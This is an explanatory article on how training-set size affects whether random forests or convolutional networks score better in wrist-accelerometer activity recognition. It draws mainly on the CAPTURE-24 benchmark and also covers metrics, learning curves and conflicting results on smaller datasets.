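# Training-set size and the ranking of deep learning against simpler models in sensor-based recognition

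## What sensor-based recognition is, and why the better model can depend on the amount of data

Human activity recognition is the task of assigning labels such as walking or sitting to stretches of sensor data from a person. The sensors are usually accelerometers in a watch, a phone or a small research device strapped to the body. Step counters, sleep trackers and health studies of how much people move all depend on it. The problem remains open after some thirty years of research. Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* that scores on Opportunity, a hard benchmark of household activities, have stagnated for more than a decade.

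Sensor-based recognition uses two main kinds of method. In the older kind, a researcher chooses which properties of the signal to measure, and a classifier built from decision trees identifies the activity from those measurements. In the newer kind, a neural network learns from the raw signal. Published comparisons differ on which performs better, partly because the number of people in their training data varies widely.

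### From a moving wrist to a labelled window

*CAPTURE-24* (Chan, Hang and colleagues, 2024) describes volunteers from Oxfordshire who wore an accelerometer on the dominant wrist during an ordinary day. The device measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes, 100 times a second, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. At rest it registers 1 g in total, so the readings show the wrist's tilt even when it is still. Ten seconds of washing up, for example, produces 1,000 readings on each axis.

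The researchers first corrected irregular sampling and used gravity as a reference to reduce differences between devices. They then cut each recording into windows, which are short pieces of fixed length that a model labels as single examples. Windows often last one to ten seconds. Theirs lasted ten seconds and did not overlap, so a full day of wear produces 8,640 windows.

A person can't tell from 3,000 accelerations that someone was washing up, so the labels had to come from photographs and diaries. The volunteers wore a camera around the neck that took a photograph every 20 to 40 seconds, and they noted their sleep in a diary. Trained annotators used the photographs to choose codes from the Compendium of Physical Activities, a standard catalogue of activities and their energy expenditure. Kitchen work, for instance, is listed at 3.3 times the resting metabolic rate. The researchers then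 merged 206 such codes into ten classes of daily activity, with washing up under household chores, or into four broader levels from sleep to moderate-to-vigorous activity.

Most ten-second windows contain no photograph, so their labels come from the photographs taken before and after. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have missed some activities and guessed at others. Some mistakes attributed to a model are therefore labelling errors.

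### Two routes from signal to label

The older approach uses features, which are numbers chosen in advance because they seem likely to distinguish one activity from another. Chan and colleagues computed 40 for each window. Half are quantiles: the minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of each axis and of the overall magnitude. The others describe correlations, the two strongest frequencies and their power, the number and height of peaks, and the orientation of the wrist. A steady walk produces a strong rhythm at one frequency, while washing up produces irregular movement around a fairly constant wrist angle. The classifier receives only the 40 features instead of the window's 3,000 readings, so it cannot recover any information the features leave out.

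A decision tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether the strongest frequency is above some threshold. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data and features; the one in *CAPTURE-24* had 3,000 trees. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a common implementation.

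A convolutional network (CNN) starts from the raw 3 × 1,000 readings. It slides short filters, in this case three readings wide, along the signal, and later layers combine their outputs over longer and longer stretches. In the network that Chan and colleagues built, the time axis shrinks from 1,000 steps to 500, 250, 125, 25, 5 and finally 1, leaving 512 numbers that summarise the window. The filters are learned rather than designed by hand, and training from scratch means fitting them from random starting weights on the labelled data alone. There are many weights to fit. One late layer alone has 786,432, because each of its 512 filters spans three steps of 512 channels. A recurrent network adds memory over time. The version in *CAPTURE-24* keeps the convolutional layers but feeds up to eight consecutive windows into a layer that reads them in order, so each label can draw on up to 80 seconds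 of context.

Haresamudram and colleagues explain that deep learning is attractive because training shapes the features for the task itself, whereas the older approach chooses features and classifier separately. However, deep learning needs a large amount of annotated data. They also doubt that the success of CNNs on photographs carries over fully to sensor data, because local patterns in multi-sensor data partly reflect how someone arranged the channels, while local shapes in a picture correspond to parts of objects.

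Both kinds of model can also benefit from using the order of events. People rarely fall asleep, sit up for ten seconds and fall asleep again, but a classifier that treats each window separately can still predict that sequence. Hidden Markov smoothing corrects a sequence of predicted labels using the probability that each activity follows another. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are only two activities, a person continues the same one from window to window with probability 0.99, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. It outputs sleep, sitting, sleep. If the person slept throughout, the two continuations and the one mistake have probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.196. If the person sat up, the two switches and the correct label have probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.00008. The first explanation is about 2,450 times more likely, so the smoother changes the middle label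 to sleep.

Smoothing will also erase a real ten-second interruption. It needs recordings of natural behaviour, because a model trained on laboratory sessions with a fixed script would learn the order of the script. Comparing a smoothed random forest with an unsmoothed CNN is unfair because the result partly reflects the smoothing.

### Scoring a model on people it has not met

A model for public use will be applied to people who weren't in its training data, so it should be tested on such people too. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, state the general principle that training data should be related to test data in the same way as to the data expected in use. In activity recognition, this requires a subject-wise split, in which no person appears in both the training and the test set. When a dataset has very few people,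 researchers often use leave-one-subject-out testing, where they test on each person in turn after training on all the others.

The alternative is to shuffle all windows together and hold out a random share. A model can then score well by recognising someone's gait, or a near-copy of a window from a few seconds earlier. *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems*, a review of the problem, cites a comparison by Dehghani and colleagues in which dividing the windows at random raised measured performance by about 10%, and by 16% when the windows overlapped.

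The choice of score also matters, because a few activities take up most of the time in everyday recordings. Sleeping, sitting and standing made up more than 60% of the Oxfordshire data. A model can therefore have high accuracy even if it rarely identifies the other activities correctly. The following table uses invented data to show how two models label the same 100 windows.

| True activity | Model A predicts sitting | Model A predicts walking | Model B predicts sitting | Model B predicts walking |
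|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting (90 windows) | 88 | 2 | 80 | 10 |
| Walking (10 windows) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Model A is more accurate than model B (92% against 89%), although it misses six of the ten walking windows. The F1 score is calculated separately for each class, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). For walking, model A has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/10, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Its F1 for sitting is 0.96. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. It is 0.73 for model A and 0.78 for model B.

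Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance would produce. Model A labels 94 of the 100 windows "sitting", and 90 of the 100 really are sitting, so random pairing would give agreement of 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852. Kappa divides the model's improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.46. Model B gets 0.56. A model that labeled every window "sitting" would have 90% accuracy and a kappa of zero. The choice of score can therefore change which of two models ranks higher, even when the amount of data stays the same.

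### Learning curves and why they cross

A learning curve plots a model's test performance against the amount of training data. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define each point as the mean error on new data after training the model separately on many training sets of size n. They average because a single training set can give an unusually low error by chance. They also advise tuning a model's settings again at each size, since settings that suit a large training set may work poorly with a small one. In activity recognition, the natural unit for n is the person, because windows from the same person resemble each other.

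Why should the curves of two models ever cross? The usual explanation splits the expected error into parts. For numerical predictions under squared error the split is exact, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives it as:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) notes that there are several competing definitions of bias and variance for classification. The idea behind them is the same. If researchers train a model on nine people, then repeat this with many other groups of nine, bias is how far the average of the models' predictions is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions change from one group to the next. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make. For example, a wrist resting on a table produces much the same sensor readings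 whether its owner is sitting or standing.

A CNN can represent a great many patterns, so with enough people its average prediction can come close to the truth. With nine people, it will also fit their quirks, perhaps one person's stiff arm and another's loose strap. This adds variance, which shrinks as n grows. A forest on 40 features has less variance because it is less able to fit such quirks and because it averages over many trees. But restricting the features also adds bias, and most of that bias remains as n grows because recruiting more people does not restore the information the features discarded.

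An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose that with n people in the training set the two models have these errors:

- simple model: 0.25 + 0.30/√n
- flexible model: 0.15 + 0.90/√n

As the number of people grows without limit, the errors fall toward the constants 0.25 and 0.15. The other terms represent each model's sensitivity to which people took part, and the flexible model's term is three times as large.

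| People in training | Simple model's error | Flexible model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The curves meet where the difference in floors, 0.10, equals the difference in sensitivity, 0.60/√n. That gives √n = 6, so the crossover point is 36 people. A team that ran a benchmark with nine people would recommend the simple model, and a team with a hundred would recommend the flexible one. Each would be right for the number of people it tested, but neither would have grounds to call its winner the better model in general. The crossover point also depends strongly on the difference in floors. If that difference were 0.05 instead of 0.10, √n would have to be 12, which puts the crossover at 144 people.

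Real learning curves sometimes cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression performing better on few examples and trees on many. Trees were the flexible model in this comparison, but "simple" and "flexible" are relative terms. On the other datasets, the curves may cross beyond the available data or not at all. With well-chosen features, a simple model can have an error floor as low as the network's. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025), in *Monash Scalable Time Series Evaluation Repository*, plot a crossing between two small CNNs on satellite data and likewise caution that such curves also depend on how well each model's built-in assumptions suit the task.

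The smooth formula is also an idealisation. It is a power law with an offset, which often fits measured curves, but Viering and Loog conclude that no single form fits them all. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, includes some on which the error temporarily rises as data is added. Chan and colleagues did measure a crossing for wrist accelerometers, at around 40 people.

### Why most datasets are small

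Recording people is easier than finding out what they were doing. Haresamudram and colleagues observe that almost anyone can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, but even experts find it hard to tell squats from walking in a motion signal. Researchers therefore can't rely on crowdsourcing, which gave image recognition its millions of labelled examples. Someone has to film the participants and then go through the film to label what they did.

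Labelling sensor recordings can take far longer than making them. In *DaRA Dataset* (Niemann, Moya Rueda and colleagues, 2026), 18 people spent about 32 hours in total on warehouse tasks. Annotators then needed 1,572 hours to label the recordings in 12 categories, and revisers needed another 361, for a total of about 60 hours of work per hour of recording. The time depends largely on how detailed the labels are. A minute of video took six seconds to label for the customer order in progress and over twelve minutes for the movements of the left hand. In *LARa*, an earlier warehouse dataset with 14 people, a two-minute recording took an annotator between 39 minutes and almost three hours.

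Taking photographs at intervals, as in the Oxfordshire study, lets the same labelling effort cover far more hours of life, but leaves gaps between pictures. Even so, the study has 231,837 labelled images, and only researchers trained in handling sensitive data may look at them. In *Reducing annotation burden in physical activity research using vision language models*, Schönfeldt, Maylor and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the labelling with software that interprets images and text. Their best such model reached a median kappa of 0.54 on new people from Oxfordshire but 0.26 on a similar study in Sichuan. The pictures don't fully explain the low Sichuan score, because one of the researchers, also working from single images, reached 0.57 there. The model was a small open one with 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what the leading systems of late 2026 could do.

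*Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a survey, still describes annotation cost as a core problem. It looks to pretraining, in which a model first learns from other, often unlabelled, recordings. Labelled datasets remain small. Among the 23 public wrist-accelerometer datasets that Chan and colleagues list besides their own, the largest has 51 people, the median is 16, and one consists of three hours from a single person.

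## CAPTURE-24: a crossover measured on 151 people

The crossover at around 40 people comes from one figure in a paper whose main purpose was to release a dataset. Chan and colleagues wanted to provide enough labelled data from everyday life for deep learning, and they used the same data to test how much is enough. Their answer depends on how they set up the benchmark, because some of the margins are so small that minor choices determine which model scores higher.

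### How the recordings came about

Most of the recordings date from 2014 and 2015, when researchers were comparing written time-use diaries with cameras and wrist sensors. They recruited 166 people through advertisements in Oxfordshire, offering a £20 voucher, and kept 151 after discarding incomplete, corrupted or poor recordings. Two-thirds of the 151 are women, and each of four age bands, from 18–29 to 53 and over, contains roughly a quarter of the group. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convenience sample from one place.

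The sensors recorded 3,883 hours, or about 26 hours per person. Labels cover 2,562 of those hours, about 17 per person. In the sleep diary, participants recorded only when they fell asleep and when they woke up. They also reviewed their photographs and removed any they did not want others to see. Before annotators could start, they had to match a reference set of labels with a kappa above 0.8, so they could still disagree with the reference on some labels.

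WISDM, the next largest public dataset by labelled hours, has 43 hours from 51 people. CAPTURE-24 has 60 times as many labelled hours but only three times as many people.

The classes are very uneven because the volunteers lived an ordinary day. *ActiNet* (Acquah, Chan and Doherty, 2025) divided the same recordings into four levels of intensity and found 40% sedentary time, 36% sleep, 20% light activity and 5% moderate-to-vigorous activity, which starts at three times the resting metabolic rate. Sixteen of the 151 people had no moderate-to-vigorous activity, but that level still makes up a quarter of the macro F1 score because macro F1 weights all four levels equally.

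### The benchmark

Chan and colleagues used the first 100 people for training and tested every model on the other 51. That gave 618,129 ten-second windows for training and 304,070 for testing.

The first task was to assign each window to one of the four intensity levels. The second was to assign it to one of ten activities: sleep, sitting, standing, walking, household chores, manual work, mixed activity, travelling in a vehicle, cycling and sports. For each task, the researchers compared a random forest and XGBoost, both using the 40 features, with a CNN and a recurrent network, both using the raw signal. They then ran all four again with hidden Markov smoothing, which makes eight models per task.

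The researchers tuned some models more than others. They used a balanced random forest, which trains each tree on roughly equal numbers of examples from each class, and otherwise kept the recommended settings because changing them made little difference. For XGBoost, they ran 100 rounds of automated search, which hardly improved on the default settings. For the CNN, they searched over the width and number of filters and the number of layers. They also tried training the CNN on altered copies of the recordings, and found slight to moderate gains from stretching the signal in time, changing its strength or shifting it by up to two seconds.

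The networks also had fewer people to learn from than the forest, which could use all 100 in the training set. The researchers fitted the networks' weights on 80 people and needed the other 20 to check when further training stopped helping.

A few details of the set-up are inconsistent. The instructions that Chan and colleagues published with their code divide the people 101 to 50 instead of 100 to 51. The paper's window counts for the groups of 80 and 20 people add up to about 2% more than its count for all 100. These discrepancies would hardly matter to a gap of 0.1 between two models, but they might matter to some of the gaps that are far smaller.

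### Scores with all 100 people

The version published in *Scientific Data* in October 2024 has the same scores as the earlier preprint:

| Model | Intensity, macro F1 | Intensity, kappa | Activities, macro F1 | Activities, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.711 | 0.665 | 0.388 | 0.514 |
| XGBoost | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.399 | 0.576 |
| CNN | 0.716 | 0.704 | 0.485 | 0.626 |
| Recurrent network | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.534 | 0.697 |
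| Random forest, smoothed | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.486 | 0.637 |
| XGBoost, smoothed | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.483 | 0.682 |
| CNN, smoothed | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.576 | 0.735 |
| Recurrent network, smoothed | 0.787 | 0.800 | 0.537 | 0.714 |

The smoothed CNN comes first in every column, but the CNN's lead over a random forest varies with the labels. The unsmoothed CNN leads the forest by 0.005 in macro F1 on the four intensity levels, which is close to a tie, and by 0.097 on the ten activities. Both comparisons use the same people, windows and kinds of model.

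A plausible explanation is that intensity depends largely on how much the wrist moves, which simple features capture well. Distinguishing household chores from manual work requires finer detail about the shape of the movement, which the 40 features may not preserve. The smoothed forest's confusion matrix fits this explanation, since most of its mistakes on the ten activities are among chores, standing, walking, manual work and mixed activity. These activities also overlap in life, as when sweeping a floor involves standing and walking, so any model would confuse them to some extent.

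The gaps between models depend on the choice of score nearly as much as on the task. On the intensity levels, the CNN leads by 0.039 in kappa, about eight times its lead in macro F1. Of the two tree methods, the forest beats XGBoost on intensity by 0.018 in macro F1, but their kappas are practically equal. On the ten activities, XGBoost leads by 0.011 in macro F1 and by 0.062 in kappa. Class balancing in the forest probably contributes to these differences. A model that has seen rare classes unusually often predicts them more readily, so it finds more of them but misclassifies some windows from common classes. Macro F1 penalizes that trade-off less than kappa does.

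Smoothing changes the scores more than switching from trees to a CNN does on the intensity task. It adds 0.078 to the forest's macro F1 and 0.084 to the CNN's. The recurrent network gains only 0.011, presumably because it already sees up to 80 seconds of context. Without smoothing, the recurrent network scores well above the CNN, but with smoothing the CNN scores higher.

On intensity, a smoothed forest beats an unsmoothed recurrent network in macro F1, 0.789 to 0.776, but loses to it in kappa, 0.772 to 0.790. On the ten activities, the network wins by either score. When both models are smoothed, the forest is 0.002 ahead in macro F1 and 0.028 behind in kappa on intensity. None of these results is wrong, but a paper that reported only one would give readers a poor idea of the others.

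### The learning curve

Chan and colleagues trained the models on varying numbers of people from the training group and tested them on the same 51 people, to see how the ranking depends on the amount of data. They did this only for the intensity levels, and plotted macro F1.

Among the models that ignore the order of events, the CNN began to outperform the random forest and XGBoost only after about 40 people, or roughly 650 person-hours of labelled data. Among the models that use the order of events, the smoothed CNN had a clear advantage only after about 30 people, or 500 person-hours. Because this second figure marks a clear lead rather than the point where the CNN first moves ahead, the smoothed curves may cross somewhat before 30 people.

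This is direct evidence for the pattern that bias-variance theory predicts. The curve can't show whether the CNN needed more people or more hours, because each person contributes around 16 or 17 labelled hours and the two rise together. At the 5% share that Acquah and colleagues found, 650 hours contain only about 32 hours of moderate-to-vigorous activity.

### How firm the figure of 40 is

The first reason for caution is that the CNN's lead after the crossover is small, so a slight change in either model's scores would move the crossover a long way. The lead over the forest is zero at about 40 people and 0.005 at 100. A rough calculation can assume that it grows by the same amount, 0.0038, with every doubling of the number of people. On that assumption, the crossover would have come at 58 people if the forest had scored 0.002 higher at every size, and at 28 if it had scored 0.002 lower.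 If the forest had scored 0.005 higher, the CNN would not have caught up until all 100 people were in the training set. Even the 95% intervals that Chan and colleagues print, which are very narrow for a test on 51 people, extend about 0.002 to either side of these scores.

Viering and Loog define a learning curve as an average over many training sets, but Chan and colleagues do not report drawing more than one group of people at each training-set size. If they drew only one, the shape of their curve partly reflects which people they happened to draw.

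Chan and colleagues describe a single search for the network's design and do not mention repeating it for smaller training sets. The design they chose is large, with 15 residual blocks (small groups of layers with a shortcut around each group). A smaller network, or one with stronger protection against overfitting, might have done better on 10 or 20 people. Keeping the same settings would have hurt the forest less, because its settings hardly affected its performance. If the researchers kept one network design throughout, the curve probably understates how well a CNN can do on small training sets, and the true crossover would come at fewer people. The final layer in the published design has six outputs, although the two tasks have four and ten classes. The dataset also comes with a six-class set of labels, so the search may have used a different task from the one on the curve.

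The horizontal axis may also overstate how many people the CNN learned from. In the main benchmark, a fifth of the networks' training participants were set aside to decide when to stop training. If the same split was used along the curve, the CNN at "40 people" learned its weights from 32. Counting all 40 is still fair, because a team with 40 volunteers would face the same choice about setting some aside.

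The curve for kappa would probably look different too. With all 100 people, the CNN leads by much more in kappa than in macro F1, which suggests an earlier crossing, but the rest of the curve could have many shapes. Chan and colleagues did not plot a curve for the ten activities. The full-data lead is largest there, which might also suggest an earlier crossing, but some of those activities are rare, and a network may need data from many people to get enough examples of cycling or sport.

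### Other tests on the same recordings

*Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (Yuan, Chan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same Oxford group, also varied the number of labelled people. It compared a forest with an 18-layer CNN, with and without pretraining. The performance of the forest and of the CNN trained from scratch depended heavily on the number of people. Adding people helped most when there were few, and the gains were roughly linear after that. The paper reports no crossover point.

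The scores with all the data come from dividing the people into five parts and testing on each part in turn, so they do not depend on one test group. The forest had a macro F1 of 0.694 and the CNN trained from scratch had 0.708. Pretraining raised the CNN's score to 0.726. Without pretraining, the CNN's lead of 0.014 is nearly three times its lead on the fixed split, but it is small compared with the variation between people, whose individual scores had a standard deviation of almost 0.1.

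Sameh, Rostami and colleagues (2025) got the opposite ranking in *Classification of 24-hour movement behaviors from wrist-worn accelerometer data*. They used ten-second windows and the same four intensity levels. They trained on 121 people, three times the supposed crossover, and set aside 15 for tuning and 15 for testing. Their random forest and their CNN both had an accuracy of about 80%. The forest had a higher macro accuracy, 77.8% compared with 72.6%. Macro accuracy is the share of each class that a model correctly identifies, averaged across classes. The forest identified 76% of the moderate-to-vigorous windows, compared with 55% for the CNN.

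Macro accuracy favours models that predict rare classes freely, so macro F1 is a useful check on these results. The published confusion matrices give a macro F1 of 0.756 for the forest and 0.742 for the CNN, so the forest still leads, but by less than it does on macro accuracy.

| Study | People used to fit the CNN | People tested | Random forest, macro F1 | CNN from scratch, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
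| Chan and colleagues | 80 | 51 | 0.711 | 0.716 |
| Yuan and colleagues | about 106 | all, in five rounds | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| Sameh and colleagues | 121 | 15 | 0.756 | 0.742 |

So the CNN lost in the study that trained it on the most people, most likely because it was a weaker network. Sameh and colleagues chose their designs from networks with one to five layers, far fewer than Chan and colleagues used. When they fed their CNN 104 hand-made features instead of the raw signal, its macro accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.8%, so it had not learned equally good features from the raw signal.

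The forest may also have been stronger because of its features. It had 104, while Chan and colleagues used 40. The number alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Sameh and colleagues found that keeping only the 60 most informative features changed the results very little, but the choice of features could still matter.

This reversal is also less certain than the scores suggest. The test group had only 15 people, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 others, the CNN's accuracy fell from about 80% to 78%, a change larger than most of the differences being compared. The two models were also not tested on exactly the same data, since the confusion matrices contain 71,592 windows for the CNN and 82,599 for the forest.

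Other networks in the same study beat the forest. Three kinds of recurrent network reached an accuracy of about 85%, and the one with the highest macro accuracy has a macro F1 of 0.784, again calculated from its confusion matrix. These networks use only the signal within a single ten-second window, so their advantage does not come from data on the minutes before and after. At 121 people, then, whether deep learning was ahead of the forest depended on the network. The crossover point depends on the pair of models and the features used, so the figure of 40 can't be carried over to another pair.

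More recent work on CAPTURE-24 mostly uses pretrained networks, so it provides little evidence about the crossover for networks trained from scratch. For example, *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.826 for a model pretrained on unlabelled recordings. Acquah and colleagues found a macro F1 of 0.764 for a smoothed forest and 0.799 for a smoothed pretrained network.

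The forest's score in that comparison differs by 0.025 from the 0.789 that Chan and colleagues got from a smoothed forest on the same dataset, with the same four levels. That difference is more than twice the smoothed CNN's lead over the smoothed forest in the original benchmark. Acquah and colleagues, however, used 30-second windows, a different set of features, 200 trees instead of 3,000 and a rule that turned any sleep shorter than an hour into sedentary time. They also calculated macro F1 for each person and then averaged. Comparing the forest's score from one paper with the network's from the other could therefore easily reflect differences between the protocols rather than the models.

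### Are comparisons on smaller datasets unreliable?

Chan and colleagues suggest, based on their curve, that existing datasets are too small for deep learning to reach its full potential, "rendering any model comparison unreliable".

Part of this follows from the evidence, since most other public datasets are smaller than the crossover size, wherever exactly it lies. Of the 23 that Chan and colleagues list, only WISDM, with 51 people, and a cooking dataset, with 43, have more than 40. None of them has close to the 650 hours of data at the crossover. WISDM has 43 hours, a fifteenth of that.

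A careful comparison on 15 people can still show which model is better for someone who has 15 people to train on, and many researchers are in that position. The threshold may also not apply to other datasets. It comes from recordings of people going about their day, where the boundaries between classes were blurred. Volunteers who follow a script in a laboratory produce cleaner signals, so a network may need fewer people to train on. In the appendix to the same paper, the CNN matches or beats the forest on a laboratory dataset of 15 people.

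CAPTURE-24's own rankings might also change with more data, because its results show that rankings can change as the training set grows and don't imply that the changes stop at 100 people. The smoothed recurrent network trailed the smoothed CNN by 0.013 in macro F1 on intensity, but it might gain more from a larger dataset. Acquah and colleagues similarly suggest that networks designed for long sequences may need more annotated data than CAPTURE-24 provides.

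Researchers could check the curve on a second group of people. Schönfeldt and colleagues describe a sister study from 2017 with 113 participants in the Chinese province of Sichuan. Training on increasing numbers of Oxfordshire volunteers and testing on the Sichuan group would show whether the CNN's small advantage carries over to people with different daily routines. Training on the Sichuan group as well would give a second estimate of the crossover.

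## Small public datasets: two studies that rank the same kinds of model differently

RealWorld is the laboratory dataset on which the CNN matched or beat the forest with only 15 people. Two years earlier, Yuan and colleagues had compared a forest with a network on the same recordings, and the forest did better. Four researchers, including Chan and Yuan, worked on both papers, so a preference for one kind of model is unlikely to explain the different results. The more likely cause is the set-up, which differed in several ways.

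### Two tables from Oxford

Chan and colleagues ran the random forest and the CNN from their main benchmark on four public datasets of wrist recordings. They note that with so few people, it is tempting to keep re-splitting the data into training and test groups until the result looks right. To avoid this, they tested on each person in turn, except on WISDM, where they divided the 51 people into ten groups, and they reported median scores.

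| Dataset | Hours | People | Random forest, median F1 | CNN, median F1 | CNN minus forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 2.7 | 16 | 0.777 | 0.604 | −0.173 |
| PAMAP2 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.810 | 0.685 | −0.125 |
| RealWorld | 18 | 15 | 0.775 | 0.806 | +0.031 |
| WISDM | 43 | 51 | 0.805 | 0.804 | −0.001 |

The forest scores about the same on every dataset, while the CNN does much worse on the two with the fewest hours of data. ADL has one more person than RealWorld, but only ten minutes of data per person instead of 70. The table is weaker evidence than a learning curve because each dataset has its own activities, and some activities may suit a network better whatever the amount of data.

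Yuan and colleagues tested seven datasets and published the mean score over people. Their network is the 18-layer CNN, here trained from scratch. (With pretraining, it beat the forest on all seven.)

| Dataset | People | Windows | Random forest, mean F1 | CNN from scratch, mean F1 | CNN minus forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 7 | 600 | 0.764 | 0.414 | −0.350 |
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 2,900 | 0.753 | 0.605 | −0.148 |
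| Opportunity | 4 | 3,900 | 0.416 | 0.383 | −0.033 |
| RealWorld | 14 | 12,000 | 0.731 | 0.705 | −0.026 |
| WISDM | 46 | 28,000 | 0.711 | 0.684 | −0.027 |
| Rowlands | 55 | 36,000 | 0.700 | 0.696 | −0.004 |
| CAPTURE-24 | 152 | 573,000 | 0.694 | 0.708 | +0.014 |

The network's deficit shrinks almost steadily as the number of windows grows, and the network leads only on CAPTURE-24, by a small margin. Opportunity fits this pattern less well if size is measured by the number of people. It has the fewest people, yet the gap is small, perhaps because both models did too badly on it for either to fall far behind.

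Both studies therefore support the claim that a network trained from scratch does clearly worse than simpler models on a few hours of data. They disagree about mid-sized datasets. On RealWorld, the CNN leads by 0.031 in one study and trails by 0.026 in the other. On WISDM, the models tie in one study and the forest has a small lead in the other.

### What could explain the disagreement

The forest has an F1 of 0.805 on WISDM in one paper and 0.711 in the other. That difference of 0.094 is about three times the largest gap between forest and network on RealWorld or WISDM in either paper, so the set-up evidently mattered more than the choice of model.

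| RealWorld | Chan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 14 |
| Testing | each person in turn | five groups of people |
| People left for training | at most 14 | about 10 |
| Readings per second | 100 in the main benchmark | 30 |
| Features for the forest | 40 | about 20 |
| Network | 15 residual blocks, tuned on CAPTURE-24 | 18 layers, 10 million weights |
| Published score | median | mean |

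The number of people available for training could explain the result. Yuan and colleagues trained on 70% of the people, used 10% to decide when to stop training and tested on the other 20%. If a network gains more than a forest from each extra person, training on 10 people instead of 14 would hurt the network more. PAMAP2 and ADL fit this explanation. On PAMAP2, both studies tested each person in turn and used nearly the same number of people, and their gaps are similar (−0.125 and −0.148). On ADL, one study used 16 people and the other 7, and the gap is twice as large in the study with 7. However, in these two datasets Yuan and colleagues also removed any activity that some people had not performed, which left five of the original 14 activities in ADL.

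The features probably don't explain the reversal. A forest with 40 features should do better than one with 20, but the forest with 40 lost. The sampling rate is also an unlikely explanation, because most human movement is slower than ten cycles per second and 30 readings a second are enough to capture that.

The choice between mean and median can change which model ranks first. Suppose a forest scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.65 on five people, and a network scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.81, 0.60 and 0.35. The network has the higher median (0.81 against 0.77) but the lower mean (0.70 against 0.74), because it scores very low on one person. The published RealWorld scores show no sign of this. In the study that used means, the network's scores had a standard deviation of 0.062 across people, against 0.119 for the forest, so a few very low scores are unlikely to have pulled the network's mean below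 the forest's.

Two other differences are harder to judge. The networks had different designs, and the tuning on CAPTURE-24 may have produced a design that also works better on other wrist recordings. The two studies may also have divided the recordings into windows differently. Eighteen hours contain 6,480 ten-second windows without overlap, but Yuan and colleagues list 12,000 for RealWorld, which suggests that their windows overlapped.

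The training group, the network design and the windows all changed together, so their effects can't be separated using the published scores. Running both networks on both divisions of the data would separate at least the first two. Publishing each person's score under each model would also help, since a gap of 0.03 between medians is weak evidence that one model is better when the middle half of the CNN's scores runs from 0.700 to 0.884.

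### HARTH: the winner that later came second to last

On one dataset, a third kind of model beat both forests and CNNs. For *HARTH*, Logacjov, Bach and colleagues (2021) recorded 22 adults in Trondheim with one accelerometer on the thigh and another on the lower back. Most of the roughly 37 hours of recordings come from ordinary working days. A chest camera filmed the participants' legs, and experts labelled the video frame by frame with 12 activities.

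The researchers compared seven models, testing on each person in turn. Four of them used 161 features from each one-second window:

- a random forest
- XGBoost
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a window the commonest label among the most similar training windows
- a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes where it leaves the widest margin

The other three were networks that learned from the raw signal: a CNN, a CNN with filters of several lengths in each layer, and a recurrent network.

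The SVM scored highest, with an F1 of 0.81, followed by XGBoost and k-nearest neighbours. The networks scored lower, and the random forest came seventh and last. Because one tree method ranked above the networks and the other below them, the result doesn't favour either trees or networks as a group.

Merging similar labels changed the ranking of the models. Logacjov and colleagues reduced the 12 activities to nine, for example by counting standing in a bus as standing. They added up the relevant rows and columns of the confusion matrices without retraining the models. The SVM still came first, but the CNN with several filter lengths moved up to second.

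The networks were better than the SVM and XGBoost at telling walking on stairs from level walking, which suggests that the 161 features leave out useful information. Logacjov and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for the networks to do well overall. The training may also have hurt their results, because every network trained for a fixed 80 passes through the data, without early stopping or extra weight on rare activities such as cycling while standing.

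Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, later tested 16 networks and three feature-based models on the same recordings. With three-second windows, the order looks very different:

| Model on HARTH | Macro F1 in 2026 | Place among 19 |
|---|---|---|
| TinierHAR, a small network | 0.802 | 1 |
| CNN-HAR, a CNN from 2015 | 0.785 | 3 |
| Random forest | 0.610 | 16 |
| SVM | 0.495 | 18 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.457 | 19 |

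The SVM, which had ranked first, came second to last, 0.115 behind the forest, which had ranked last. The best network scored 0.802, slightly below the SVM's original 0.81, so the ranking reversed largely because the SVM's score fell by more than 0.3 on the same 22 people.

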